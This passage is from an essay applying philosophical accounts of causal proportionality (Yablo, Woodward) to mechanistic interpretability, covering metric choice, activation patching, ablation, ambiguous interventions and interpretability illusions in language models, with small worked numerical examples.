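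Yablo's texts support both sides. On the page that Woodward cites, which Harbecke quotes, Yablo writes that "normally the more proportional candidate is to be preferred", whereas a necessary condition would always apply. Rubenstein also quotes a 2003 paper in which Yablo says that proportionality should be traded off against naturalness, so naturalness can sometimes outweigh it.

But when Yablo states the principle formally in the paper on superproportionality, it begins "c causes e only if", wording that also appears in Yablo's *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*. The principle requires that no part of c screens c off, and that c screens off whatever it is part of. "Part" has an unusual meaning here: red is part of scarlet because anything scarlet is red and something more. Since red screens off scarlet, the principle taken literally makes the scarlet claim false. The surrounding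 text is milder. Just before the principle, Yablo says that we want causes to be proportional "as far as possible", and just after it, that a more proportional event is a "better candidate" for the role of cause.

The most plausible interpretation is that Yablo thinks proportionality usually decides which candidate is the cause, although other considerations can outweigh it. Rubenstein suggests a similar view, on which true causal claims strike the best balance between proportionality and other virtues. The scarlet claim could then be false in Sophie's case, where red is more proportional and no less natural, even if causation doesn't always require proportionality. This interpretation would also reconcile Woodward's two reports, since the 2021 report is about "this particular case". But it doesn't fully account for the words "only if", which allow no exceptions.

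Even on this interpretation, scarlet still matters to the pecking. Rubenstein explains that Yablo's 1992 paper has other terms for candidates that are not the cause. A property that is too specific may still be "causally sufficient", and one that is too general may be "causally relevant". Yablo therefore recognizes much of what Woodward wants to say about scarlet without calling it a cause.

### Causal exclusion

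It is easier to see why the problem matters when the competing causes are a mind and a brain. Yablo introduces it with a scene from Ray Bradbury's novel *Dandelion Wine*, in which a twelve-year-old boy stands in a cupola at dawn and orders the town to wake up. Alarm clocks ring, the courthouse clock booms, and he believes he is causing it all. But the clock's machinery already guarantees that it will boom, so we conclude that his orders contribute nothing. This reasoning assumes what Yablo calls the exclusion principle, which states that X is causally irrelevant to an outcome if factors distinct from X causally guarantee that outcome.

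The principle becomes a problem when we apply it to the boy's own finger. If earlier physical events guarantee that the finger will move, and his decision to move it is distinct from those events, the principle implies that the decision is as irrelevant to the movement as his orders are to the clock. The same argument can be made against every mental cause of a physical effect.

Yablo first responds that a mental state is related to its neural realizer (the brain state that underlies it on a given occasion) much as red is related to scarlet, so the two aren't separate in the way that the boy's order and the clock are. Everyone accepts that a target's redness can make a difference to a peck even when its being scarlet was sufficient for the peck. This response allows mental states to be causally relevant, but someone who insists on a single cause could still choose the brain state.

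Yablo uses proportionality to choose between candidate causes. Suppose a headache makes someone wince, and they would still have winced if a different brain state had realized the same headache. The headache then screens off the brain state from the wince, which makes the headache the better candidate for the cause. On a reading where the two compete, the headache replaces the brain state as the cause.

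Rubenstein's companion survey, *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, points out a limit to this strategy. A critic can accept that the brain state is too specific to be "the cause" and still insist that it was sufficient for the wince, which would leave the headache no causal role. To answer this, we have to reject the exclusion principle itself, and then we no longer need to rule out the brain state as a cause to preserve the headache's causal role.

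Woodward explicitly declines to say that a true higher-level causal claim excludes the corresponding lower-level claim. In an example from his 2008 paper, a monkey intends to reach for something and does so. Some change to the intention would have prevented the reach, and so would some change to the neural state that realized the intention, so both are causes by (M*). The claim about the intention can still be more informative than the claim that this exact neural state caused the reach, because it can imply that other realizations of the same intention would have had the same result.

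This leaves Woodward without an argument that some philosophers wanted. If the neural state were not a cause of the monkey's behavior, psychology would clearly explain that behavior better. Woodward's view implies only that the psychological explanation can be just as good.

### Rivals inside a language model

Yablo and Woodward were writing about minds and brains, but the argument also applies to language models. When pythia-1b processes "The keys to the cabinet", its late attention head outputs a list of 256 numbers. This list determines the value of the subject-number direction, but infinitely many other lists would give the direction the same value. The direction's having that value is therefore a more general property than the head's having that exact output, just as red is more general than scarlet. The effect to be explained is that "are" gets a higher logit than "is".

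On a competitive reading, at most one of these properties is the cause. To decide which, we would keep the direction at its actual value, change the rest of the head's output, and see whether the model still preferred "are". If it did, the direction would screen off the exact output, and the exact output would not be the cause of the preference. If it didn't, the direction would not be enough to produce the preference and so could not be its cause. The patching experiment by Yao and colleagues changed only the direction, so it shows that the direction makes a difference but not whether the rest of the output does too.

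On Woodward's view, the same experiment shows that both the direction and the exact output are causes, so we don't have to choose between them. The only way to change the direction is to overwrite the list of numbers, so replacing the direction also changed the exact output. It would be very odd to say that the researchers reversed the model's preference by overwriting these numbers, but that the numbers were not among the causes of that preference.

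We learn much more from an explanation that cites the direction and gives the logit difference at each of its values than from a bare list of the 256 numbers. As with the weight in Hitchcock's picture-hook example, the list becomes just as informative once we add the function that links it to the effect, with the rest of the network held fixed. This addition wouldn't help on the competitive reading, because the exact output would still be too specific however much we knew about its effects.

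The choice also affects whether we read two research findings as conflicting. Suppose one team attributes a model's verb preference to a direction, and another attributes it to the exact activation that contains the direction. If the competitive reading is correct, at least one team has made a false causal claim. On Woodward's account, both claims can be true, and the teams disagree only if they predict different results for some intervention.

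### From screening off to conditional irrelevance

Woodward nevertheless considers Yablo's introduction of screening off an important achievement, and he generalizes it with his own notion of conditional irrelevance. A variable Y is irrelevant to an effect E, conditional on another variable X, if X and Y each make a difference to E, but once an intervention has fixed the value of X, no further change to Y that is compatible with that value makes any difference to E. For example, the exact shade of Sophie's target makes a difference to whether she pecks, because changing it from scarlet to blue stops her. But once we have fixed the target as red, changing it to another shade of red has no effect. The definition also covers sets of variables with many values, and philosophers have since extended Yablo's test to effects that are only probable.

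Conditional irrelevance is also more demanding, because it covers every change in detail that X allows. According to Harbecke, Yablo follows Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis in evaluating claims about what would have happened, roughly by considering the possible situations most similar to the actual one. Suppose a pigeon pecks at every shade of red except maroon. It has pecked at a scarlet target, and the most similar red alternative is crimson. If the target had been red but not scarlet, it would have been crimson, and the pigeon would still have pecked, so red screens off scarlet. But shade is not irrelevant conditional on red, because changing the target from scarlet to maroon would stop the pecking.

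Yablo's and Woodward's requirements can also give different results in pythia-1b. With the direction fixed, the head's output can still vary in 255 other dimensions. A small change in those dimensions might leave "are" ahead while a larger one puts "is" ahead. In that case the direction could pass Yablo's test against the exact output but fail Woodward's requirement, because the rest of the output would not be conditionally irrelevant.

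## Choosing the effect to be explained

Whether a variable explains pythia-1b's verb preference well depends on what we mean by the preference. We could mean that "are" gets a higher logit than "is", or we could mean the size of the gap between the two logits. (P*) applies only to a fixed effect, so we have to choose one before comparing neurons, directions or other variables. The choice also determines how fine-grained the causes must be, since an on/off plural detector might fully account for the first effect but not for the second.

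### A model with three numbers

Suppose a language model has only two tokens in its vocabulary, A and B. Its final activation is a list of three numbers, h = (h₁, h₂, h₃), each of which can take any value. The logits are

z(A) = 2h₁ + h₂ + 3h₃
z(B) = h₁ − h₂ + 3h₃,

and the logit difference, D, is

D = z(A) − z(B) = h₁ + 2h₂.

The term 3h₃ appears in both logits, so it cancels in D. By (M*), h₃ causes each logit, and its coefficient is the largest of the three in both. But no intervention on h₃ changes D.

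With two tokens, the softmax formula reduces to p(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−D)). If the activation is (1, 1, 0), the logits are 3 and 0, so D is 3 and the probability of A is about 0.95. If it is (1, −1, 0), the logits are 1 and 2, so D is −1 and the probability of A is about 0.27.

Which of the three numbers an explanation should cite depends on the effect being explained. An explanation of the logit of A omits a large dependence if it leaves out h₃, but an explanation of D should not cite h₃. Woodward makes the general point in a footnote to the 2018 paper, where he says that the idea of giving more information about the factors a target depends on isn't well defined unless we specify the target. He admits that this makes the requirement relative to investigators' interests.

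Woodward thinks any theory of explanation has to let us choose which effect to explain. He doesn't argue for this at length, but it is hard to see an alternative, since we can't rank explanations without saying what they explain. Even Franklin-Hall, who asks whether higher-level explanations are better for reasons unrelated to human limitations, has to specify the event to be explained, such as a car crash or a pigeon's peck.

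Interests matter less once we have chosen the effect. If the effect is D, h₃ is irrelevant whatever anyone would prefer. But a researcher who had spent months studying h₃ could make it look important by switching the effect from D to the logit of A after seeing the results, which is a good reason to fix the effect beforehand. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that interpretability researchers in general state their estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question, because different papers use words like "mechanism" and "circuit" for different quantities.

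### Adding a constant to every logit

Raising h₃ by 1 adds 3 to both logits and leaves the probabilities alone. The same is true of any constant c that we add to every logit, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same amount:

exp(z(w) + c) / Σ exp(z(v) + c) = e^c exp(z(w)) / (e^c Σ exp(z(v))) = p(w).

A raw logit therefore has no natural zero. A logit of 12 could belong to the model's most probable token or to one it almost never produces, depending on the other logits. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) points out that commercial services typically reveal only log probabilities, from which nobody can recover the raw logits. The differences between logits are still recoverable, so D is measurable even when its two components aren't.

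*Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes how the arbitrary constant can mislead researchers who study image classifiers. They often use heatmaps to show which parts of an image support a classification. If we add the same constant to one feature's weight for every class, the probabilities stay the same, but the heatmap makes that feature look more important.

Researchers sometimes use a single logit as the effect. In a study of how models close parentheses, *Failure by Interference* (2025) measures the correct token's logit divided by the largest logit. This division doesn't remove the arbitrary constant. In the small model, the ratio for A at (1, −1, 0) is 1/2. Raising h₃ by 1 changes the logits to 4 and 5 and the ratio to 4/5, but A's probability stays at 0.27.

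The rule about constants has an exception. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) notes that some models pass their logits through a nonlinear function before the softmax to stop them from growing too large. If a model replaces each logit z with 10 tanh(z/10), for example, then logits of 3 and 0 end up about 2.9 apart, but adding 10 to both beforehand leaves them only 1.0 apart. In these models we should measure logits after this step.

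### Five candidate effects

In the small model, h₃ affects every token equally. Real vocabularies are much larger, and a component might raise the logits of some tokens and not others. Suppose we add a third token, C, whose logit is always 0. At (1, 1, 0) the probability of A is now 0.91. Lowering h₃ to −1 leaves D at 3 but reduces the probability of A to 0.49, because C becomes more probable and both A and B become less probable.

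The table compares five possible effects, with values for the two-token version. The last two columns show whether h₃ is a cause of each effect.

| Effect | At (1, 1, 0) | At (1, −1, 0) | h₃ a cause? | h₃ a cause if we add C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 3 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Logit difference D | 3 | −1 | No | No |
| Probability of A | 0.95 | 0.27 | No | Yes |
| Whether A or B ranks higher | A | B | No | No |
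| Whole distribution | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.27, 0.73 | No | Yes |

The right effect to choose depends on what we want to know. If we want to know why the model produces A at all, we should explain the probability of A, and h₃ belongs in the explanation. It doesn't belong there if we want to know why the model gives A a higher probability than B. In the keys example, a component that makes a verb more probable after "cabinet" might raise "are" and "is" equally. It would help to explain why "are" is probable, but not why "are" is more probable than "is".

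Even when two effects have the same causes, an intervention can be large when measured by one and small when measured by the other. Raising h₂ by 1 always adds 2 to D. Starting from (1, 1, 0), this raises the probability of A by 4 percentage points, from 0.95 to 0.99. Starting from (1, −1, 0), the same change raises the probability by 46 points, from 0.27 to 0.73, and makes A more probable than B.

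Rankings don't show changes that leave the same token ahead. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons that cause such changes in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. These "entropy neurons" write mostly in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero, so they have little direct effect on the logits. But they make the final activation larger, and the rescaling step before the unembedding then shrinks all the logits together. The small model has no rescaling step, but we can imitate the result by halving its logits at (1, 1, 0). D falls from 3 to 1.5 and the probability of A falls from 0.95 to 0.82, but A stays ahead.

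*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing three entropy neurons from GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy of its predictions (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) by over 3 percent but changed its prediction error by only 0.1 percent. Entropy neurons could therefore help explain how strongly a model prefers "are", yet be irrelevant to which verb it prefers.

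The whole distribution captures all of this, but it is hard to explain. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a complete explanation would have to account for the probability of every one. Explaining several effects at once generally requires finer-grained causes than explaining one.

### Evidence from patching experiments

Researchers who use activation patching also have to choose an effect, which they call a metric. There was little agreement about which metric to use when Zhang and Nanda compared several in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). One of their tests used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". They ran the model on an altered sentence, restored one attention head's output from the original run, and measured how far the original answer recovered.

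Two heads in GPT-2 small are known to push against the right answer, so restoring them should make it less likely. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. They detected both heads when they measured logit difference, but only one when they measured probability. Altering the sentences had already reduced the probability of the original answer to 0.03 on average, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03, and the detection threshold was 0.027. When they replaced all the names, the starting probability was 0.0005, and they missed both heads using probability but still detected both using logit difference.

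The metric also affected where they found the important computations. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and restored its MLP outputs at different tokens. The total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. A reader would probably conclude from the first figure alone that the last token had a special role, but might not from the second.

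Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference, mainly because it cancels the contribution of any head that boosts all names equally. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, add that it suits transformers, whose components add their outputs to a running sum. A component can easily raise a logit difference by a fixed amount, but the same contribution might raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. They also warn against metrics based on rank, which can make a restored component look decisive merely because it pushes the right answer over a threshold that many others had brought it close to. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) likewise prefers logit difference to counting how many predictions an intervention flips, because a patch that lowers the difference from 3.5 to 0.5 removes most of it without flipping the prediction.

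Logit difference can mislead too, because it can improve when the model becomes worse at the wrong answer rather than better at the right one. Suppose the small model is at (1, −1, 0), where D is −1, and a patch damages it so that both logits become 0. D rises to 0, which looks like partial recovery even though the patch restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately. This kind of damage can't explain the main result in pythia-1b, because it would only bring the difference toward zero, and patching the 18 neurons and the head reversed the model's preference.

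A logit difference can also reflect causes unrelated to the behavior we want to explain. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. "Is" is more common than "are", so such a neuron could change the difference between their logits without carrying any information about the subject. One remedy is to subtract the wrong verb's logit from the correct verb's and average the results over equal numbers of singular and plural subjects. The contribution of a neuron that always favors "is" by the same amount then cancels out.

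More recent work mostly follows the 2023 recommendation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises choosing a metric that isolates the behavior of interest, and says a logit difference is often more informative than one token's probability. *Beyond Patching* (2026) builds its main measure from logit differences. It uses only the first token of longer answers, which fails when both answers begin with the same token. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses logit difference when the right and wrong answers are single tokens, and a difference in probabilities for other tasks.

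The usual metric for the whole distribution is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it a good choice for comparing a model's full output, though for a specific task it may track variation we don't care about. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports that the divergence is sometimes infinite for Pythia-160M because software rounds the model's smallest probabilities to exactly zero.

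The choice of metric remains a source of disagreement between studies. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that switching between logits and probabilities can reverse the ranking of important components. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing many metrics, since this takes little compute, and trusting logit difference most when the results differ. That is sensible advice for exploring a model, but if two metrics correspond to different effects, they can give different results without either being wrong, and (P*) then has to be applied to each effect separately.

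### The range of prompts

Causal claims under (M*) are relative to background circumstances. For a language model, the prompt supplies most of these, so we have to state which prompts an explanation covers.

In the small model, whether h₁ is a cause can depend on which effect we choose. Suppose h₁ can be only 1 or −1, and the effect is whether A or B ranks higher. If the prompt makes h₂ equal to 1, D is either 3 or 1, and A ranks higher whatever h₁ is. If the prompt makes h₂ equal to 0, D is either 1 or −1, and h₁ determines which token ranks higher. So h₁ causes the ranking for the second prompt but not for the first. If the effect is D instead, h₁ is a cause for both prompts, because changing it from −1 to 1 adds 2 to D.

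In a real network, a component's effect on the logit difference can also vary with the background. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the effect measured by patching a component partly reflects the states of other components. They argue that researchers can't reliably remove these interactions between components and should report them as useful information.

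The contrast between the two prompts in a patching experiment also determines which effect the experiment can explain. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these can reveal components that respond to the person, but not those that make the model expect a country, since a country should follow both prompts. Swapping "keys" for "key" likewise won't reveal what makes pythia-1b expect a verb.

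Lan and colleagues recommend trying several sets of prompts and recording how the results vary. However, different lists of components don't by themselves show that the model works differently on each set. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits (sets of connections that reproduce a behavior) from five Pythia models performing a copying task, varying how common the tokens in the prompts were. The circuits contained different connections, but those found with rare tokens generally worked on common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. A smaller test on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

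For the keys example, we could define the effect as pythia-1b's logit for "are" minus its logit for "is" after openings like "The [noun] to the [noun]", with each noun either singular or plural. An explanation could fully satisfy (P*) for this effect and still give us no information about how the model produces a verb in a question, where the verb comes before its subject.

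## Testing a candidate for false and omitted dependence

Once we have chosen an effect and a set of prompts, we can test candidate causes by intervening on the network. A procedure for this follows from Woodward's distinction between asserting a dependence that doesn't exist and omitting one that does, though he gives none for language models himself.

1. State the claimed dependence precisely enough to predict the effect at each value of the candidate.
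2. Set the candidate to values across its range, leaving the other causes alone.
3. Compare the outputs with the predictions. A mismatch reveals a false dependence.
4. Hold the candidate fixed and change something that the claim leaves out. If the effect changes, the claim omits a dependence.

In the small model, where D = h₁ + 2h₂, we can test the claim that D rises by 1 whenever h₁ does. If we start from (1, 1, 0) and set h₁ to −1, 0, 1 and 2 in turn, D is 1, 2, 3 and 4, which fits the claim. But if we hold h₁ at 1 and lower h₂ from 1 to −1, D falls from 3 to −1, so an explanation that cites only h₁ omits D's dependence on h₂.

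The formula D = h₁ + 2 makes a stronger claim with the same gap, and it is false. It fits all four results and implies that D is 3 whenever h₁ is 1, but D is −1 at (1, −1, 0).

The claim that h₃ raises the preference for A asserts a false dependence, because raising h₃ raises both logits equally and leaves D unchanged. Someone who recorded only the logit of A would wrongly conclude that the same experiment confirmed the claim.

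### Ablation, patching and setting a direction

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average. Ablation can show that an explanation omits a component that matters or cites one that doesn't. But it compares the component's actual value with only one alternative, and the result depends on which one we choose. At (1, 1, 0), setting h₃ to zero changes nothing because h₃ is already zero, yet h₃ has the largest coefficient in the logit of A.

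Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another prompt. This value is usually more realistic than zero, and we can use it to test which components carry the difference between the two prompts. Like ablation, patching can reveal both false and omitted dependence, but only for the ways in which the two prompts differ.

We can also set a direction to values of our own choosing. This is the best way to do the second step of the procedure, because it covers values between and beyond those that the prompts supply. It can show that a claim misdescribes how the output depends on the direction, for example by describing a gradual change as a switch. The risk is that we choose values the network never reaches by itself.

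None of these interventions supports conclusions about untested prompts without further assumptions. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a researcher who makes a model refuse a request by changing an activation. The experiment shows that this change affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the researcher has found the mechanism of refusal or that the change would work against new attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

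### Two prompts give two values

Suppose the original prompt gives the small model the activation (1, 1, 0) and an altered prompt gives it (1, −1, 0). Researchers often call these prompts "clean" and "corrupted". If we patch the whole activation from the corrupted run into the clean one, D falls from 3 to −1. The cause variable in this experiment has only two values, clean and corrupted. Like the scarlet/cyan variable, it gives accurate information about those two cases but no information about other activations.

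Patching the three numbers separately doesn't fix this. Patching h₂ lowers D all the way to −1, while patching h₁ does nothing, because h₁ is 1 in both runs. But h₁ is also a cause of D. With a different pair of prompts, giving (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), patching h₁ lowers D from 3 to 1 and patching h₂ does nothing.

Two values also leave the form of the dependence open. At least three functions fit the results for h₂ in the first pair.

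| Claimed dependence, with h₁ = 1 | h₂ = −1 | h₂ = 0.5 | h₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 1 + 2h₂ | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| D = 3 if h₂ is positive, otherwise −1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| D = 1 + 2h₂³ | −1 | 1.25 | 3 |

Setting h₂ to 0.5 gives a D of 2, which rules out the second and third functions.

Using more prompts helps only if they add different values of the candidate. In pythia-1b, the subject-number direction might have one narrow range of values for sentences with plural subjects and another for those with singular subjects. Even with 192 pairs, we would then learn little about what happens between the two ranges. We would have to set the direction to intermediate values to find out whether the logit difference changes steadily or jumps.

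### Ambiguous interventions

Testing a coarse variable is also difficult because there may be several ways to give it the same value. Spirtes and Scheines illustrate this in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* with a hypothetical case about cholesterol. Total cholesterol is made up of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. In their simplified version, LDL and HDL can each be low or high, and total cholesterol is medium if one is high and the other low.

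| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

If a doctor brings a patient's total cholesterol to a medium level, the probability of heart disease could be 0.1 or 0.8. The intervention is ambiguous because it doesn't specify the levels of the two components. Spirtes and Scheines warn that a randomized trial wouldn't reveal the problem. A trial of one drug might find a probability of 0.1 and a trial of another drug 0.8, but neither trial alone would show that the method of changing cholesterol mattered.

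Observing patients doesn't give the right answer either. Spirtes and Scheines assume that 20 percent of people have high HDL and, independently, 40 percent have high LDL. About 61 percent of people with medium total cholesterol then have heart disease, but no way of setting an individual's cholesterol to medium produces that probability.

In a second version of the example, the probability of heart disease at medium total cholesterol is 0.3 whichever component is high. The two ways of setting total cholesterol to medium therefore have the same effect on heart disease. They still have different effects on another disease that depends only on HDL, so an intervention can have a definite effect on one variable but not on another.

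Woodward mentions ambiguity as a possible argument for (M**), the stricter condition that all interventions making a given change in X must have the same effect on Y. "Not scarlet" is ambiguous between colors such as maroon and blue, and the scarlet claim fails (M**) for that reason.

But (M**) requires only one suitable pair of values, so it doesn't exclude every ambiguous variable. If we extend it to probabilities, total cholesterol satisfies it even in the first version. Total cholesterol can be low in only one way and high in only one way, so moving from low to high always changes the probability of heart disease from 0.4 to 0.3. We have to test each value separately to find the ambiguity.

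The same problem arises when researchers turn a feature "on" in a language model. If we describe pythia-1b's ten plural-sensitive neurons as a single detector, many combinations of their outputs could count as "on", and these might have different effects on the verb. In the small model, let S be the sum h₁ + h₂. We can set S to 2 with (2, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) or (0, 2, 0), which make D equal to 2, 3 and 4 respectively. In general, D = S + h₂, so fixing S alone does not determine D.

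A rule for carrying out the intervention makes an experiment repeatable but may not remove the ambiguity. One natural rule is to raise h₁ and h₂ by equal amounts until S reaches 2. This takes (1, −1, 0) to (2, 0, 0), where D is 2, and (−1, 1, 0) to (0, 2, 0), where D is 4. We should therefore set the variable in several ways and report the range of results, which Spirtes and Scheines consider the most informative answer when nothing more is known.

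How much the ambiguity matters depends on the effect we want to explain. Suppose h₁ is 1 and a feature counts as on whenever h₂ is positive. D can then be any number above 1, so turning the feature on doesn't have a definite effect on D. It does have a definite effect on the ranking, because token A always ranks above token B. Turning the feature off is ambiguous even for the ranking, since A ranks higher if h₂ is 0 and B ranks higher if h₂ is −1.

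### Components that compensate for an ablation

Ablating a component sometimes has little effect even though the network normally relies on it. Millière and Buckner note that researchers can deactivate many attention heads without much observable change in performance. Those heads may do very little, or later components may compensate for their loss.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* cites work by McGrath and colleagues (2023) that found such compensation in large language models. Some components are normally inactive on a task but become active when an earlier one fails. GPT-2 small also has "backup" heads for completing sentences with the right name.

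Suppose, with invented figures, that one head contributes 2 to a logit difference of 3. A later head contributes nothing while the first is intact, but 1.5 when the first is ablated. Ablating the first head lowers the logit difference by only 0.5. If the later head made up the full 2, the ablation would not change the logit difference, and we might wrongly drop the first head from the explanation.

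The remedy is to keep the later head at its original output during the ablation. The logit difference then falls from 3 to 1, which shows the first head's full contribution. Millière and Buckner's definition of a direct cause requires this test, because under that definition X directly causes Y only if changing X would change Y with all other variables fixed.

Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Removing the head from the working network causes a drop of 0.5, while its direct contribution is 2. An explanation that treats the two heads as separate variables can represent both facts, so by (P*) it is better than one that gives a single figure for the first head.

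### Activations that no input produces

An intervention can also have a large effect that tells us little about how the network normally works. This happens when a patch creates an activation that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, argue that such activations are common, and give a geometrical example. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and so lies outside the disc.

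In tests, three widely used methods all moved activations away from the natural distribution. One of them, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a direction, or a subspace made up of several directions, by training it to have the intended effect when patched.

Unnatural activations can be harmless if what is unusual about them doesn't affect the rest of the network. They are more troublesome if they activate a pathway that is inactive for natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small circuit that sorts inputs into classes A and B by adding up the outputs of three hidden units. Inputs in class A score 0.25 or 0.5, all of it from the first two units, and inputs in class B score 0. The third unit is inactive for every natural input.

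They then added the average difference between the two classes to activations from class B. One of these activations now scored 0.5, as an input from class A might, but the entire score came from the third unit. A researcher who looked only at the score would conclude that the intervention had reproduced the normal route to class A.

The intervention establishes a real dependence, because the circuit's score would change if its activation changed in this way. A claim about every possible activation would have to include this dependence. But the experiment doesn't support the claim that natural inputs reach class A by this route, and that claim asserts a false dependence. Grant and colleagues likewise stress that whether an unnatural activation is harmful depends on the claim we want to test. We should therefore state the range of activations that an explanation covers, as well as the range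 of prompts.

One remedy is to check how unusual each patched activation is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models, measures how far an activation lies from the component's average, adjusted for how much the activation's values normally vary. By default it flags distances above 2. It treats a flagged activation as harmless if the patch has less than a tenth of the effect it might have had, and as a possible problem otherwise.

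The right threshold depends on the number of dimensions. For normally distributed activations, the typical distance is about the square root of that number. If we applied the measure to all 256 numbers in the output of pythia-1b's late head, an ordinary activation would have a distance of about 16, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly every activation. We can avoid this by first checking the measure on natural activations.

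Grant and colleagues propose training methods like DAS so that patched activations stay close to natural ones with the intended values. In a synthetic test, this reduced their measure of the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and the interventions still worked more than 99 percent of the time. They caution that a smaller distance reduces the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it.

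Testing in more contexts also helps. In an extended version of the circuit, the same patched activation leads to class A in some contexts and to a third class in others, and a test in only one context could miss this difference.

### When part of an activation does more than the whole

Patching a single direction can create an especially misleading hidden pathway. Makelov, Lange and Nanda illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. Its hidden units are a = x, b = 0 and c = x, and its output is 2b + c. The input reaches the output only through c, because a has no effect on the output and b is always zero.

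For an input of 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Suppose we patch the direction halfway between a and b from the second run into the first. This changes a + b from 1 to 5 but keeps a − b at 1, which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. If we instead replace both a and b with their values from the second run, we get (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1, so the first patch's effect on the output doesn't show that the network stores its input in that direction.

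The direction works by combining two units, a and b. Unit a differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output, while unit b could affect the output but never varies. The patch uses the variation in a to change b. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

They found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small, on sentences about John and Mary like those Zhang and Nanda used. They used DAS to find a direction in layer 8's MLP that seemed to carry information about the order of the two names, and ran the same search on the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much of the logit difference between the right and wrong names each patch removed. A figure above 100 percent means the patch reversed the average preference.

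| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction, without the part that later computation ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching the direction in the MLP removed nearly half of the logit difference, but patching all 3,072 neurons slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect depended on a component that the MLP's output weights map to zero. Those weights turn 3,072 numbers into 768, so they map at least 2,304 dimensions to zero, and many such directions are possible. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

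The direction in the residual stream did much better on both checks. They recommend patching the residual stream because every earlier component's contribution to that position must pass through it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice. It also chooses subspaces by how independently they vary rather than by how much patching them changes the output, which makes the method less likely to select an illusory direction.

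Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" because they see these results as simply facts about how networks represent information. They also argue that the test in the second row of the table would reject good explanations. In the tiny network, patching c from 5 into 1 gives an output of 5. Removing the part of this direction that the output weights ignore reduces the output to 1.8, so c itself would count as illusory.

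This calculation depends on keeping the remaining part of the direction at its shortened length. If we rescale it to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, the hidden units become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. The test then can't distinguish unit c from the illusory direction, because the output weights in this network respond to only one direction and both candidates pass. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their tiny network, since rotating the hidden layer would swap the two directions' roles.

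The evidence from GPT-2 is therefore more important, but Wu and colleagues consider it weak. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's prediction in at most 4.2 percent of cases, whereas Wu and colleagues often achieved about 85 percent in their own work on another model. They interpret the low figure as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so one that removes almost half of the logit difference is significant even if it rarely changes the prediction by itself.

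Woodward's distinction between true and more informative claims helps here, although neither side uses it. By (M*), the MLP direction is a cause of the logit difference, because changing the direction changes the logit difference. Wu and colleagues are right that this is a fact about the network. But it would be a mistake to claim that the order of the names normally affects the logit difference through this direction in the way the patch suggests. Changing the order changes the whole MLP activation, and patching all of it doesn't shift the preference toward the wrong name.

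*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains more generally how a part can have a larger effect than the whole. If we divide an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect on the output.

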